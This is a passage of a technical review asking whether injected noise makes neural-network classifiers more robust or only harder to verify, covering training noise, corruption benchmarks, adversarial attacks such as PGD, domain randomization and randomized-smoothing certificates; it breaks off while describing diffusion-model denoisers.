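# Does injected noise make learned systems more robust, or only harder to verify?

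## What counts as injected noise, and what would it mean for it to help?

Noise injection means deliberately adding random numbers to a system that learns from data, usually a neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs match known examples. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), engineers first used noise for regularization, meaning any measure that keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Later they also tried it as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the model get them wrong.

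Researchers disagree sharply about what the noise achieves. *Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) argued that for any deterministic classifier there is a randomized one that withstands attack better. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) concluded that randomness is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a robust defence and can make one worse. Some of this disagreement is real, but much of it arises because "noise", "robust" and "verify" each have several meanings.

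### Where the noise enters, and when

The simplest place to add noise is the input. Given a trained classifier f and an input x, the system draws a random ε and returns f(x + ε). The draw usually comes from a Gaussian distribution, whose standard deviation σ sets the typical size of the noise. Engineers can also inject noise into the weights or the activations, which are the intermediate values passed from one layer of the network to the next. *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a procedure for adding noise to both inputs and weights. For an input of i numbers and a network of k weights, take i + k independent Gaussian draws, add a separate draw to each input number and each weight, and run the network once. *Output Randomization* (2021) adds noise to the model's output instead.

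A randomized ensemble keeps several trained networks and picks one at random for each query. It adds no noise to any number, but *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) groups it with input noise and weight noise under one definition, because each amounts to picking a deterministic classifier at random from some family.

When noise is injected matters as much as where. Training noise is present only while the network learns, so the finished network always gives the same output for the same input. Common examples are dropout, which sets some of a layer's outputs to zero at random, and random alteration of training images. Run-time noise is present when the system makes predictions. Many designs use both. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes a "noise layer" that stays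 active in training and testing, so the network learns to cope with the noise and loses little accuracy. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) describes a similar approach for spam filters and intrusion detectors built from random forests, which are large collections of decision trees.

A system with run-time noise can also answer from one draw, or run the network on many draws and return the most common answer. It can make fresh draws for every query or reuse old ones. A computer's random number generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. Lucas and colleagues reset the seed before every prediction, so their system adds noise to each input but is still deterministic.

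Injected noise is different from accidental nondeterminism, which is variation in output that nobody chose. Some of this variation comes from low-level arithmetic, and *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) notes that this kind can be switched on or off but not seeded. In language models served over the internet, the main cause is that the number of requests a server processes together keeps changing, according to an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that Willison (2025) quotes. Engineers can remove accidental variation without removing the deliberate randomness. With the serving software described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the model still picks its words at random, but a user who supplies the same seed gets the same text again.

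### One draw and the average of all draws

A simple example is a classifier whose input is a single number. The right answer is always A, but the classifier returns B for inputs between −0.05 and 0.05 and A for all others. Without noise, it is wrong every time the input is 0.

Now suppose the system adds one Gaussian draw with σ = 0.5 before each prediction. The answer is wrong only if the draw lands within 0.05 of zero, which has probability 2Φ(0.05/0.5) − 1 ≈ 0.08, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. If the system takes many draws and lets the majority decide, about 92% of the votes go to A and the result is right.

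| System | Chance of error at the middle of the sliver | Same answer on every query? |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | Yes |
| One fresh draw | 8% | No |
| Majority of three fresh draws | 1.8% | No |
| Majority of five fresh draws | 0.45% | No |
| Exact majority over all possible draws | 0% | Yes |

The bottom row involves no chance at all. For each class c, let p_c(x) be the probability that f(x + ε) equals c. These probabilities depend on f, x and σ and on nothing else. A system that answers from one draw picks its label at random according to them. The majority over all draws is the function

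g(x) = the class c for which p_c(x) is largest,

and g returns the same label for the same x for ever. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call f the base classifier and g the smoothed classifier, and they use g to prove that a prediction is stable. Chance comes back in only because nobody can calculate p_c(x) exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues therefore estimate it by sampling, with a probability of error that they can make as small as they like. In the same way one can estimate the area of a lake by dropping pebbles at random on a map, and the lake's area is not random.

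The average can also be approximated without sampling at run time. In *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*, Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020) trained a single network to approximate it, so each prediction takes one evaluation and no noise. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes storing a set of draws in advance and taking a majority vote over them. With enough stored draws, the fixed classifier's loss under attack is, with high probability, close to the random classifier's.

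The word "enough" matters here, as the sliver shows. Suppose the system stores a single draw, say 0.3, and uses it for every query. It now gets the input 0 right, but it is wrong on every input from −0.35 to −0.25. The sliver has moved but is just as wide. With three stored draws and a vote, the error disappears everywhere unless two of the draws lie within 0.1 of each other. Storing the noise makes the answer repeatable, but removing the error takes a vote over several draws.

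At σ = 0.5, the vote fails in the middle of any wrong region wider than about 0.67, because more than half the draws land inside it. If B had been the correct answer in that narrow band, the vote would have given the wrong answer there. Noise of a given size therefore helps only where the right answer does not change over distances of that size.

A fair test of how much of the benefit comes from randomness compares the random system with the best deterministic system that could replace it, which is rarely an undefended network. When nobody is attacking, randomness is unnecessary. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that randomized and deterministic classifiers can reach the same lowest error in that case. This is because a random mixture's error rate is the average of its members' error rates, and some member must do at least as well as the average.

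This argument fails when there is an attacker, because the attacker has to choose an input before the system makes its random draw, and an input that fools one member may not fool another. Even so, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, with two classes, any random classifier can be matched or beaten by some deterministic one. They reconcile this with the contrary result of Pinot and colleagues by noting that Pinot's result assumes a particular, "regularized" adversary, and that theorems about all possible classifiers need not hold for the restricted families that engineers can train. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* that much of the theory covers only two classes. Not every deterministic substitute works, either. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*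 (2023) constructs two linear classifiers whose plain average is easier to attack than either one alone.

### Robust to what?

A camera may meet fog, blur or sensor noise that its training images lacked. Researchers call such untargeted damage common corruptions. Nobody has chosen it to cause mistakes, so the natural measure is accuracy on a sample of damaged or otherwise unfamiliar inputs. An adversary, by contrast, searches for the input that does the most harm. The natural measure there is the worst case within some budget of permitted change, which for a classifier h and a budget r gives the adversarial risk:

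R(h) is the average, over examples (x, y), of the largest value of P(h(x + δ) ≠ y) over all changes δ of size at most r.

Here y is the correct class, and the probability P covers the system's own random draws.

"Size" also needs a definition, because a claim of robustness means very little without the distance measure and the largest change allowed. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number. Cohen and colleagues note that an L2 distance of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, the full range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. In L-infinity terms, the first change is about thirty times as large as the second. An attacker who may shift every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8 levels can reach an L2 distance of about 12.

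Attackers also differ in what they know. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the usual definitions. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, while a black-box attacker has little or none and can typically only send inputs and see the outputs. For random systems, the white-box definition doesn't specify whether the attacker knows the random draws. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything except the draws, which is reasonable if the draws are fresh but favors the defender if the seed never changes. NIST also lists tampering with the random number generator as a possible attack.

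The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest, and takes a step that way. If the total change to the input now exceeds the permitted budget, PGD moves the input back to the nearest allowed point, then repeats the process. When the model is random, the gradient changes with every draw of the noise, so a competent attacker averages it over many draws, a method called gradient averaging or expectation over transformation.

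A network's robustness to noise and its robustness to PGD can differ even on a single image. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports an image that a network classified correctly, but misclassified about 1.7% of the time when Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 was added to every value. PGD found an error at an L2 distance of only 0.12, whereas the noise typically moves a 224-by-224 colour image by about 19. The image was apparently close to a small region of errors that random noise rarely hits but a search like PGD can find reliably.

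### What "harder to verify" can mean

One complaint about noise is that results cannot be repeated. A system that bases each answer on a single fresh draw of noise may label the same patient's scan differently on different days, and *Distributional Adversarial Loss* gives this as a reason to remove the randomness from critical decisions. Recording and reusing the random seed solves much of this problem, provided that "other environmental factors are all the same" (*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, 2022).

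A separate complaint is that noise makes robustness tests unreliable. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under the attacks tried, so a weak attack can make the model look more robust than it is. Noise can weaken an attack by scrambling its gradients without removing the adversarial examples, which is a form of gradient masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends rerunning the attack with the randomness held fixed. If it still fails, the attack is probably broken.

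An attacker's repeated queries can also make a tester's results misleading. If a system is right with probability p on each independent query, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N, as Lucas and colleagues point out. Against the one-draw classifier in the sliver, an attacker therefore has a better than even chance of at least one error within nine tries, and a 98% chance within fifty. A tester who queries each input once would report 92% accuracy there, which is close to useless for judging a spam filter that a sender can try all day.

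The remaining complaint is that a property cannot be proved. Formal verification means proving that a system meets a stated property for every input in a given set, for instance that no change smaller than r alters the label. Cohen and colleagues distinguish exact methods, which determine whether such a change exists, from conservative ones, which either prove that none exists or reach no conclusion. A proof yields a certified radius, the distance around an input within which the prediction stays the same. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions are proven not to change within a chosen radius.

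For a system that answers from one draw, the property to prove has to be a bound on the chance of error. Gaussian noise can reach any distance, so the one-draw classifier has some chance of landing in the sliver from every input on the line. That makes "the answer is always A" false at every input, but one can prove that the chance of error never exceeds 8%. The stricter property does hold for the exact majority vote, which always answers A.

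## Does noise during training prepare a model for unfamiliar inputs?

Adding noise during training changes the classifier, whereas the majority vote repairs the sliver without changing it. Each time an example comes up, the engineer adds new random noise to the input and keeps the correct answer the same. The network then adjusts its weights to the altered example, and any benefit that lasts after training is in those weights.

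### How noise smooths a model

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what small amounts of noise do. Take a network with a single output y(x), a correct value t, and the squared error (y(x) − t)². Add to the input a random vector ξ whose components are independent Gaussian draws with variance σ². Expanding the output to second order gives

y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + ξ·∇y + ½ ξᵀHξ.

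Here ∇y is the gradient, the slope of the output in each input direction, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the output bends. Now subtract t, square, and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξ average to zero. The product of two components averages to σ² if they are the same component and to zero otherwise. Up to order σ², this leaves

average of (y(x + ξ) − t)² ≈ (y − t)² + σ²‖∇y‖² + σ²(y − t) tr H,

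where tr H is the sum of the second derivatives along each input direction.

The first term is the ordinary error. The second penalizes steepness and equals the noise variance σ² times the squared gradient. The third is awkward because it can be negative. (Bishop prints it with an extra factor of ½, which doesn't affect the argument.) It is negligible at the best solution if the noise is small, the data are plentiful and the network is flexible enough to output the average correct value for each input. The trained network then differs from that average only by an amount of order σ², and since the third term already carries a factor of σ², it is of order σ⁴. Individual correct values may still scatter widely around the output, as long as the scatter averages to zero.

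Suppose two networks fit the examples equally well, one with a slope of 10 at each example and the other with a slope of 1. At σ = 0.1, the penalty is 1 for the steep network and 0.01 for the gentle one, so training with noise favours the gentle one. For a linear model y = w·x, the formula is exact, and the penalty σ²‖w‖² is the one used in ridge regression.

The penalty is deterministic, so an engineer can add it directly to the training error instead of injecting noise. Bishop shows that the two methods are equivalent for small σ. In a companion report, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995), he recommends direct regularization for most practical applications. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) point out in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* that noise also requires more training, because the network has to see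 each example many times before the noise averages out.

Reed and colleagues also give a description that helps explain larger noise, in which the network effectively learns the correct function blurred by the noise. Training noise therefore removes narrow features, as the majority vote does, whether they are mistakes or real parts of the correct function.

Dropout has a similar effect inside the network. It removes each activation with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average unchanged. If the next layer computes a weighted sum Σ wᵢaᵢ of the activations aᵢ, dropout gives that sum a variance of p/(1 − p) × Σ wᵢ²aᵢ². With squared error and a linear output, this variance adds to the training error. The penalty is largest when a few activations supply most of the sum, so training favors weights that spread the sum over many activations.

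### What image classifiers gain

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. The usual test is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, each at five strengths, to photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C does the same to small images from CIFAR-10's ten classes.

Three early studies trained networks on images with added Gaussian noise: *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) and *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020). The table shows some of their accuracy results, in percent, first for ordinary training and then for training with noise. Impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise, turns random pixels black or white.

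| Study and test | All corruptions | Impulse noise | Glass blur | JPEG compression | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C | 77 → 83 | 54 → 83 | 57 → 80 | 80 → 91 | 90 → 72 | 82 → 57 |
| *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, ImageNet-C | 45 → 53 | 38 → 66 | 26 → 39 | 56 → 64 | 60 → 54 | 45 → 39 |
| Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet-C | 39 → 49 | 24 → 57 | 27 → 38 | 53 → 62 | 46 → 44 | 39 → 39 |

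Average scores overstate how well training with noise prepares a network for unfamiliar inputs, because several of the test corruptions are themselves noise. When Rusak and colleagues left those out, the gain shrank from about ten points to about five (42.3% to 47.1%), all of it on types of corruption the network had never seen. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, falling from 76.1% to 75.9%. Other studies found larger losses on clean images. Yin and colleagues lost 2.6 points, and Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, measured a 6% relative loss alongside an 11% relative gain on corrupted images.

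The training procedure probably explains part of the difference. Rusak and colleagues started from a network already trained on clean photographs, used a single tuned noise level (σ = 0.5), and left half the images in each batch clean. They got worse results when they started from random weights.

Yin and colleagues looked to spatial frequency to explain why training with noise makes networks worse at handling fog and contrast changes. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry overall light and shade to fine ones that carry detail. Photographs have most of their energy in the broad patterns, while Gaussian noise spreads its energy equally across all frequencies, so it swamps the fine detail first. A network trained with noise therefore learns to ignore fine detail and depend on the broad patterns, which fog and contrast changes disturb. To test this, the team added noise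 of a fixed total size, confined to chosen frequencies. At the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained one, but at high frequencies the noise-trained network was far better.

The frequency account predicts the effects of noise training well for high-frequency damage but poorly for other kinds. It implies that training on noise with the same frequency profile as fog should help against fog, but this training lowered accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74% to 46%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad patterns, because broad patterns make up most of the picture.

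A network trained on noise can still fail when the same kind of noise is slightly altered. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that a noise-trained network scored 57% on images with the strongest Gaussian noise, but 10% on the published version of the same test, which stores the noisy images as compressed JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two sets of images.

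Greater variety in training seems to help more than noise alone. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, after removing its brightness and contrast changes to avoid overlap with the test. It reached 86% on CIFAR-10-C, with 95% on both fog and contrast, and slightly improved clean accuracy. Current work tends to combine noise with other augmentations. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), for example, compares its method with a range of augmentations, including patches of random noise, and excludes the test sets' noise types from that training. It also tests on a second collection of corruptions, chosen to be more diverse.

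In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) damaged between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images with Gaussian noise, impulse noise or blur, and trained ten networks at each setting. Damaging 5–10% of the images brought most of the benefit, and strong damage to many images hurt performance on clean ones. However, they tested each network on the kind of damage it had trained on, so the results don't show whether this training prepares a network for unfamiliar kinds of damage.

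Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, alternated clean and noisy training, typically with one noisy pass through the data after every five clean ones. They report better accuracy on clean images, corrupted images and artistic renderings of ImageNet objects, with the best results when they combined this schedule with other augmentations. Convolutional networks, which process an image in small neighbourhoods, gained more from impulse noise, while vision transformers, which relate distant parts of an image directly, gained more from Gaussian noise.

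Their theory describes Gaussian noise as a penalty on the curvature of the training error. For squared error, this agrees with Bishop's penalty on the slope of the output, because half the curvature of (y − t)² is exactly ‖∇y‖² + (y − t) tr H. The gain on clean images needs a further explanation, and Wiemann and colleagues suggest that bursts of noise knock training out of poor solutions. That would help the search for good weights, separately from any smoothing.

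### Does one kind of noise prepare a network for another?

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found that training on noise did not prepare networks for unfamiliar noise. They trained networks from random weights to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount within fixed bounds. The two kinds of noise look much alike to humans. The team then trained networks on eight image conditions at once, leaving out only one of the two noises. Accuracy on the missing noise was 11–14%, compared with about 6% for chance and above 70% for a network trained on that noise.

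Three years later, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, reported good transfer from Gaussian noise to salt-and-pepper noise. They also collected 102 real photographs of vehicles in bad weather. A network trained on artificial noise recognized more of these than an ordinary network did, but the two did equally well on 102 clear photographs.

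Rusak and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to much stronger noise. This can't be the full explanation, because Jang and colleagues also used very strong noise. In their transfer test, the training images kept only a fifth of their original contrast, and the rest was noise. A likelier cause is that the networks had different starting points. Jang and colleagues took a network already trained on clean photographs and trained it further on a mixture of clean and noisy ones, whereas Geirhos and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. The teams also used different training noise, one Gaussian and the other uniform. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the conflict remains partly unexplained.

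The studies agree, more than their headline findings suggest, that robustness to one kind of corruption often does not transfer to others. Jang and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise alone did not help with cloud-like noise, in which neighbouring pixels vary together, and that training on cloud-like noise alone did not help with Gaussian noise. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), which shapes injected noise to match a network's own responses to damaged images, found limited transfer among corruptions that add noise or alter brightness, with the most between Gaussian and impulse noise. Robustness to rotation, motion blur or changes of perspective did not transfer to other corruptions.

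Noise training helps only a little against deliberate attacks, which are a harder test. If a linear classifier has an error rate μ under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the distance to its nearest error is σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, that distance is 0.23. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% increases it only to 0.31. Rusak and colleagues tried an attack that could change each pixel value by at most a quarter of one brightness level. Accuracy was 18% for the ordinary network, 28% for the noise-trained one and 59% for one trained on examples made to fool it (adversarial training). But the adversarially trained network scored only about 60% on clean images.

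### Random worlds and random actions

Robotics researchers apply the same idea to whole scenes. Training robots in simulators is cheap, but a simulator never matches reality exactly. Domain randomization randomly varies the simulator's appearance and physics during training, including textures, lighting, camera position, friction, and mass. If the range is wide enough, the real world looks to the robot like another variation of the simulator.

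Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with unrealistic random textures (*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, 2017). It then located objects in real camera images to within about 1.5 centimetres. Seo and colleagues trained walking controllers for two models of humanoid robot while randomizing the robot's dynamics, the terrain and sudden pushes (*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, 2025). The engineer has to choose what to vary, so the method depends on guessing which differences between simulation and reality will matter.

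Randomness can also enter through the robot's own actions. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error. The policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also rewards the policy for staying random, by maximizing the expected total of r + αH, where r is the ordinary reward, H is the entropy of the action probabilities (zero when one action is certain, largest when all are equally likely) and α sets the weight of the entropy bonus. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that this objective, in some cases with a modified reward, gives a lower bound on performance against an adversary who can alter the rewards or the environment within certain limits.

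A single decision among n actions shows where the protection comes from. Let α = 1, and let the adversary replace each reward r(a) by r̃(a), provided that exp(r(a) − r̃(a)), averaged over the n actions, is at most 1. The adversary can then cut the reward for one action only by raising it for another. In the worst case the policy still expects

E[r] − (log n − H).

A policy that always takes the same action has entropy H = 0 and can lose log n, because the adversary knows which action to make worse. A policy that chooses evenly among all n actions has H = log n and loses nothing. As the paper's title indicates, this covers only some disturbances. The permitted set excludes changes that make every action worse at once.

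### Proofs about the finished model

In these cases, training noise helps mainly against changes that resemble it, and the results with fog and JPEG compression show that resemblance is hard to judge in advance. Engineers can switch the noise off after training, which makes verification easier. Different seeds still produce different networks, but proving something about any one of them is in principle no harder than proving it about a network of the same design trained without noise.

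Training noise smooths a network, but this doesn't prove that the network is robust. If the network's slope never exceeded L anywhere, an input change of size r could change the output by at most Lr. Training noise lowers the average squared slope near the training examples, but it doesn't limit how steep the slope can be elsewhere.

Engineers can usually remove the noise after training, but maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is an exception. Eysenbach and Levine's robustness guarantee applies to a policy that keeps choosing actions at random. Making the trained robot always take its most likely action gives repeatable behaviour, but removes the entropy the guarantee depends on.

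## How can averaging over noise prove that a prediction is stable?

Averaging a network's predictions over noise puts a provable upper limit on the slope of the averaged output, and the proof doesn't require looking inside the network. Training with noise alone gives no known limit. The averaging technique, called randomized smoothing, replaces the base classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which returns the majority vote of f over noisy copies of the input. Suppose f labels 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph "dog". A slightly altered photograph has nearly the same noisy copies, so f must still label most of them "dog". The proof bounds how far that share can fall for an alteration of a given size.

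### An idea from data privacy

Differential privacy is a way of adding noise to the answers a database gives, so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record is in it. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, noticed that the same mathematics applies to an image if its pixels take the place of the records. Let A(x) be the output of a network with noise inside it. Suppose that for any two inputs x and x′ within a chosen distance, and for any set S of possible outputs,

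P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ K · P(A(x′) ∈ S) + b,

where K is a little above 1 and b is close to 0. (Privacy researchers write K as e^ε and b as δ.) The average score of each class then obeys the same inequality. Apply it once to the leading class, whose score may fall, and once to its best rival, whose score may rise. The leader stays ahead everywhere within that distance if its average score is more than K² times the rival's plus (1 + K)b. With two classes, K = 1.5 and b = 0.01, the leader needs more than 70% of the total.

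Lecuyer and colleagues could add the noise to the input or after a later layer, provided they limited how much the earlier layers could amplify a change to the input. They produced the first classifier for ImageNet with proven robustness, but their guarantee always understated how robust the smoothed classifier was. Cohen and colleagues then found the exact limit for Gaussian noise.

### Why a small shift cannot overturn a large majority

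Let p be the share of noisy copies of x that f assigns to class A, and suppose p is more than half. The theorem is that g returns A for every input whose L2 distance from x is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

If the share q of the runner-up class is also known, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which reduces to the shorter formula when q = 1 − p.

The proof starts with any shift δ of length d. The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. Let S be the set of inputs that f labels A. We know only that S contains a share p of the first cloud's mass, and we need to find the smallest share of the second cloud's mass that it could contain.

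Start with the two densities. At a point z, the density of the second cloud divided by that of the first is

exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − d²/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies along the direction of the shift. Points behind x are rarer in the second cloud than in the first, and points well ahead of x are more common.

S holds the smallest share of the second cloud when it contains the points with the lowest ratios, which are all the points behind a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Any other set with the same share p replaces some points behind the boundary with points ahead of it. The replacements have the same total weight in the first cloud but more in the second, so they can only raise A's share of the second cloud. This argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test for telling two distributions apart.

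The rest is arithmetic in one dimension. Along the direction of the shift, the first cloud is an ordinary Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so a boundary with a share p behind it must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. The second cloud's centre is closer to the boundary by d. Its share behind the boundary is therefore

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

and this is more than half exactly when d < σΦ⁻¹(p).

For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, A keeps at least 91% of the votes after a shift of 0.5 and at least 63% after a shift of 1.0. A is guaranteed a majority for any shift smaller than about 1.16.

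The proof assumes nothing about f, which may be a network of any size and may even be random. It does require the ratio of the noise densities to be known at every point. An engineer who injects the noise knows its distribution exactly, but the exact distribution of the noise in a camera is rarely known.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because the real classifier might be the flat-boundary one. That classifier is linear, so the formula matches the earlier one for the distance from an input to a linear classifier's nearest error. For other classifiers, the certified radius can be much smaller than the true one. In the sliver example, 92% of the votes at zero go to A, so the certified radius is 0.70, although the exact vote returns A on the whole line. Cohen and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the certified radius can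 be arbitrarily close to zero when the true radius is infinite.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a second proof, which limits how fast a class's score can change. The score at x is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p now varies with x. Moving the input by a distance d changes the score by at most d. The score is zero where the class has exactly half the votes, so a class with a score of 1.16 keeps its majority if the input moves by less than 1.16. This limit holds however steep the base classifier is.

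### From votes to a certificate

Cohen and colleagues estimate p by sampling, in four steps:

1. Run f on a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on a large, fresh batch of n noisy copies and count the votes k for the candidate.
3. From k and n, calculate a lower bound on p that is too high with probability at most α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

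The second batch has to be fresh because a class may win the first batch partly by luck, and reusing those votes would then overestimate its share.

The usual lower bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of p at which k or more votes out of n would have probability exactly α. When all n votes agree, pⁿ = α, so the bound is α^(1/n). The table shows the results for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Votes for the class | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
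|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 49% | none (abstain) |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 98.7% | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |

Allowing for sampling error reduces the radius only slightly when the vote is slightly split. With 9,900 votes out of 10,000, the radius is 1.11, compared with 1.16 if p were known to be 99%. The allowance matters more when the vote is unanimous, because the sample size then limits the radius. Even for a classifier that would never change its answer, increasing the number of copies from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the maximum radius only from 1.60 to 1.91. For each input, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false radius.

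Certifying a radius is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for one ImageNet photograph, using 100,000 noisy copies. Predicting a class without a radius is much faster because it only requires finding which class is ahead. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, though the system abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also force abstentions by moving an input to a point near the edge of its radius where the vote is almost tied.

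*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these runs. The method approximates the network near the input by a linear function, calculates how noise would spread its outputs, and samples from that simpler distribution. On small devices this was up to 494 times as fast. The paper presents the result as a formal guarantee. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' certificate, though, it relies on an approximation, and its confidence interval accounts only for the error from sampling that approximation, not for the difference between the approximation and the network.

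The certificate must also account for every noisy draw. Some systems discard draws on which the network is unsure and take a majority vote over the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows how this can produce a false certificate. In its one-dimensional example, with σ = 1, the system labels draws below −1 as 0 and draws above 1 as 1, and discards the rest. For the input −0.1, 18.4% of draws fall below −1 and 13.6% fall above 1. Label 0 therefore has 57.6% of the votes, which would give a radius of 0.19, but the majority changes at zero, only 0.1 away. The error comes from dividing by the number of draws kept, which changes as the input moves. Using the shares of all draws in the two-class formula gives exactly 0.1.

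### Teaching the classifier to see through the noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier usually recognizes the noisy copies, which are far from the original image. At σ = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise typically moves a 224-by-224 colour image by an L2 distance of about 194, while the certified radius in the table above is at most 1.91. Ordinary networks are not trained on images this noisy, and Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy falls sharply when the base classifier has been trained only on clean ones.

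One remedy is to train the network on images with the same Gaussian noise. The engineer also adds the noise at prediction time, so it doesn't matter here that noise training often transfers poorly to other kinds of damage. Using this training and σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 and reached 67% accuracy on clean images.

Salman and colleagues improved on this by attacking the smoothed classifier during training. Their attack takes several noisy copies of an image, averages the network's probability for the correct class, and searches for a small change to the original image that lowers the average. The network then trains on noisy copies of the changed image. Certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base classifier, gave noticeably worse certificates.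 The guarantee still comes entirely from the same theorem, which certifies a larger radius because the new training makes the base classifier's votes less divided.

The other remedy leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a denoiser, a second network that tries to remove the noise before the classifier sees the input. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this for existing classifiers, using specially trained denoisers, but didn't quite match the certified accuracy of noise training. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form a single base classifier. If the denoiser fills in the wrong details, the system may choose the wrong class or certify a smaller radius, but the certificate is still valid.

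Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the special denoiser with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. In training, a diffusion model sees mixtures of the form

√a · (clean image) + √(1 − a) · (Gaussian noise),

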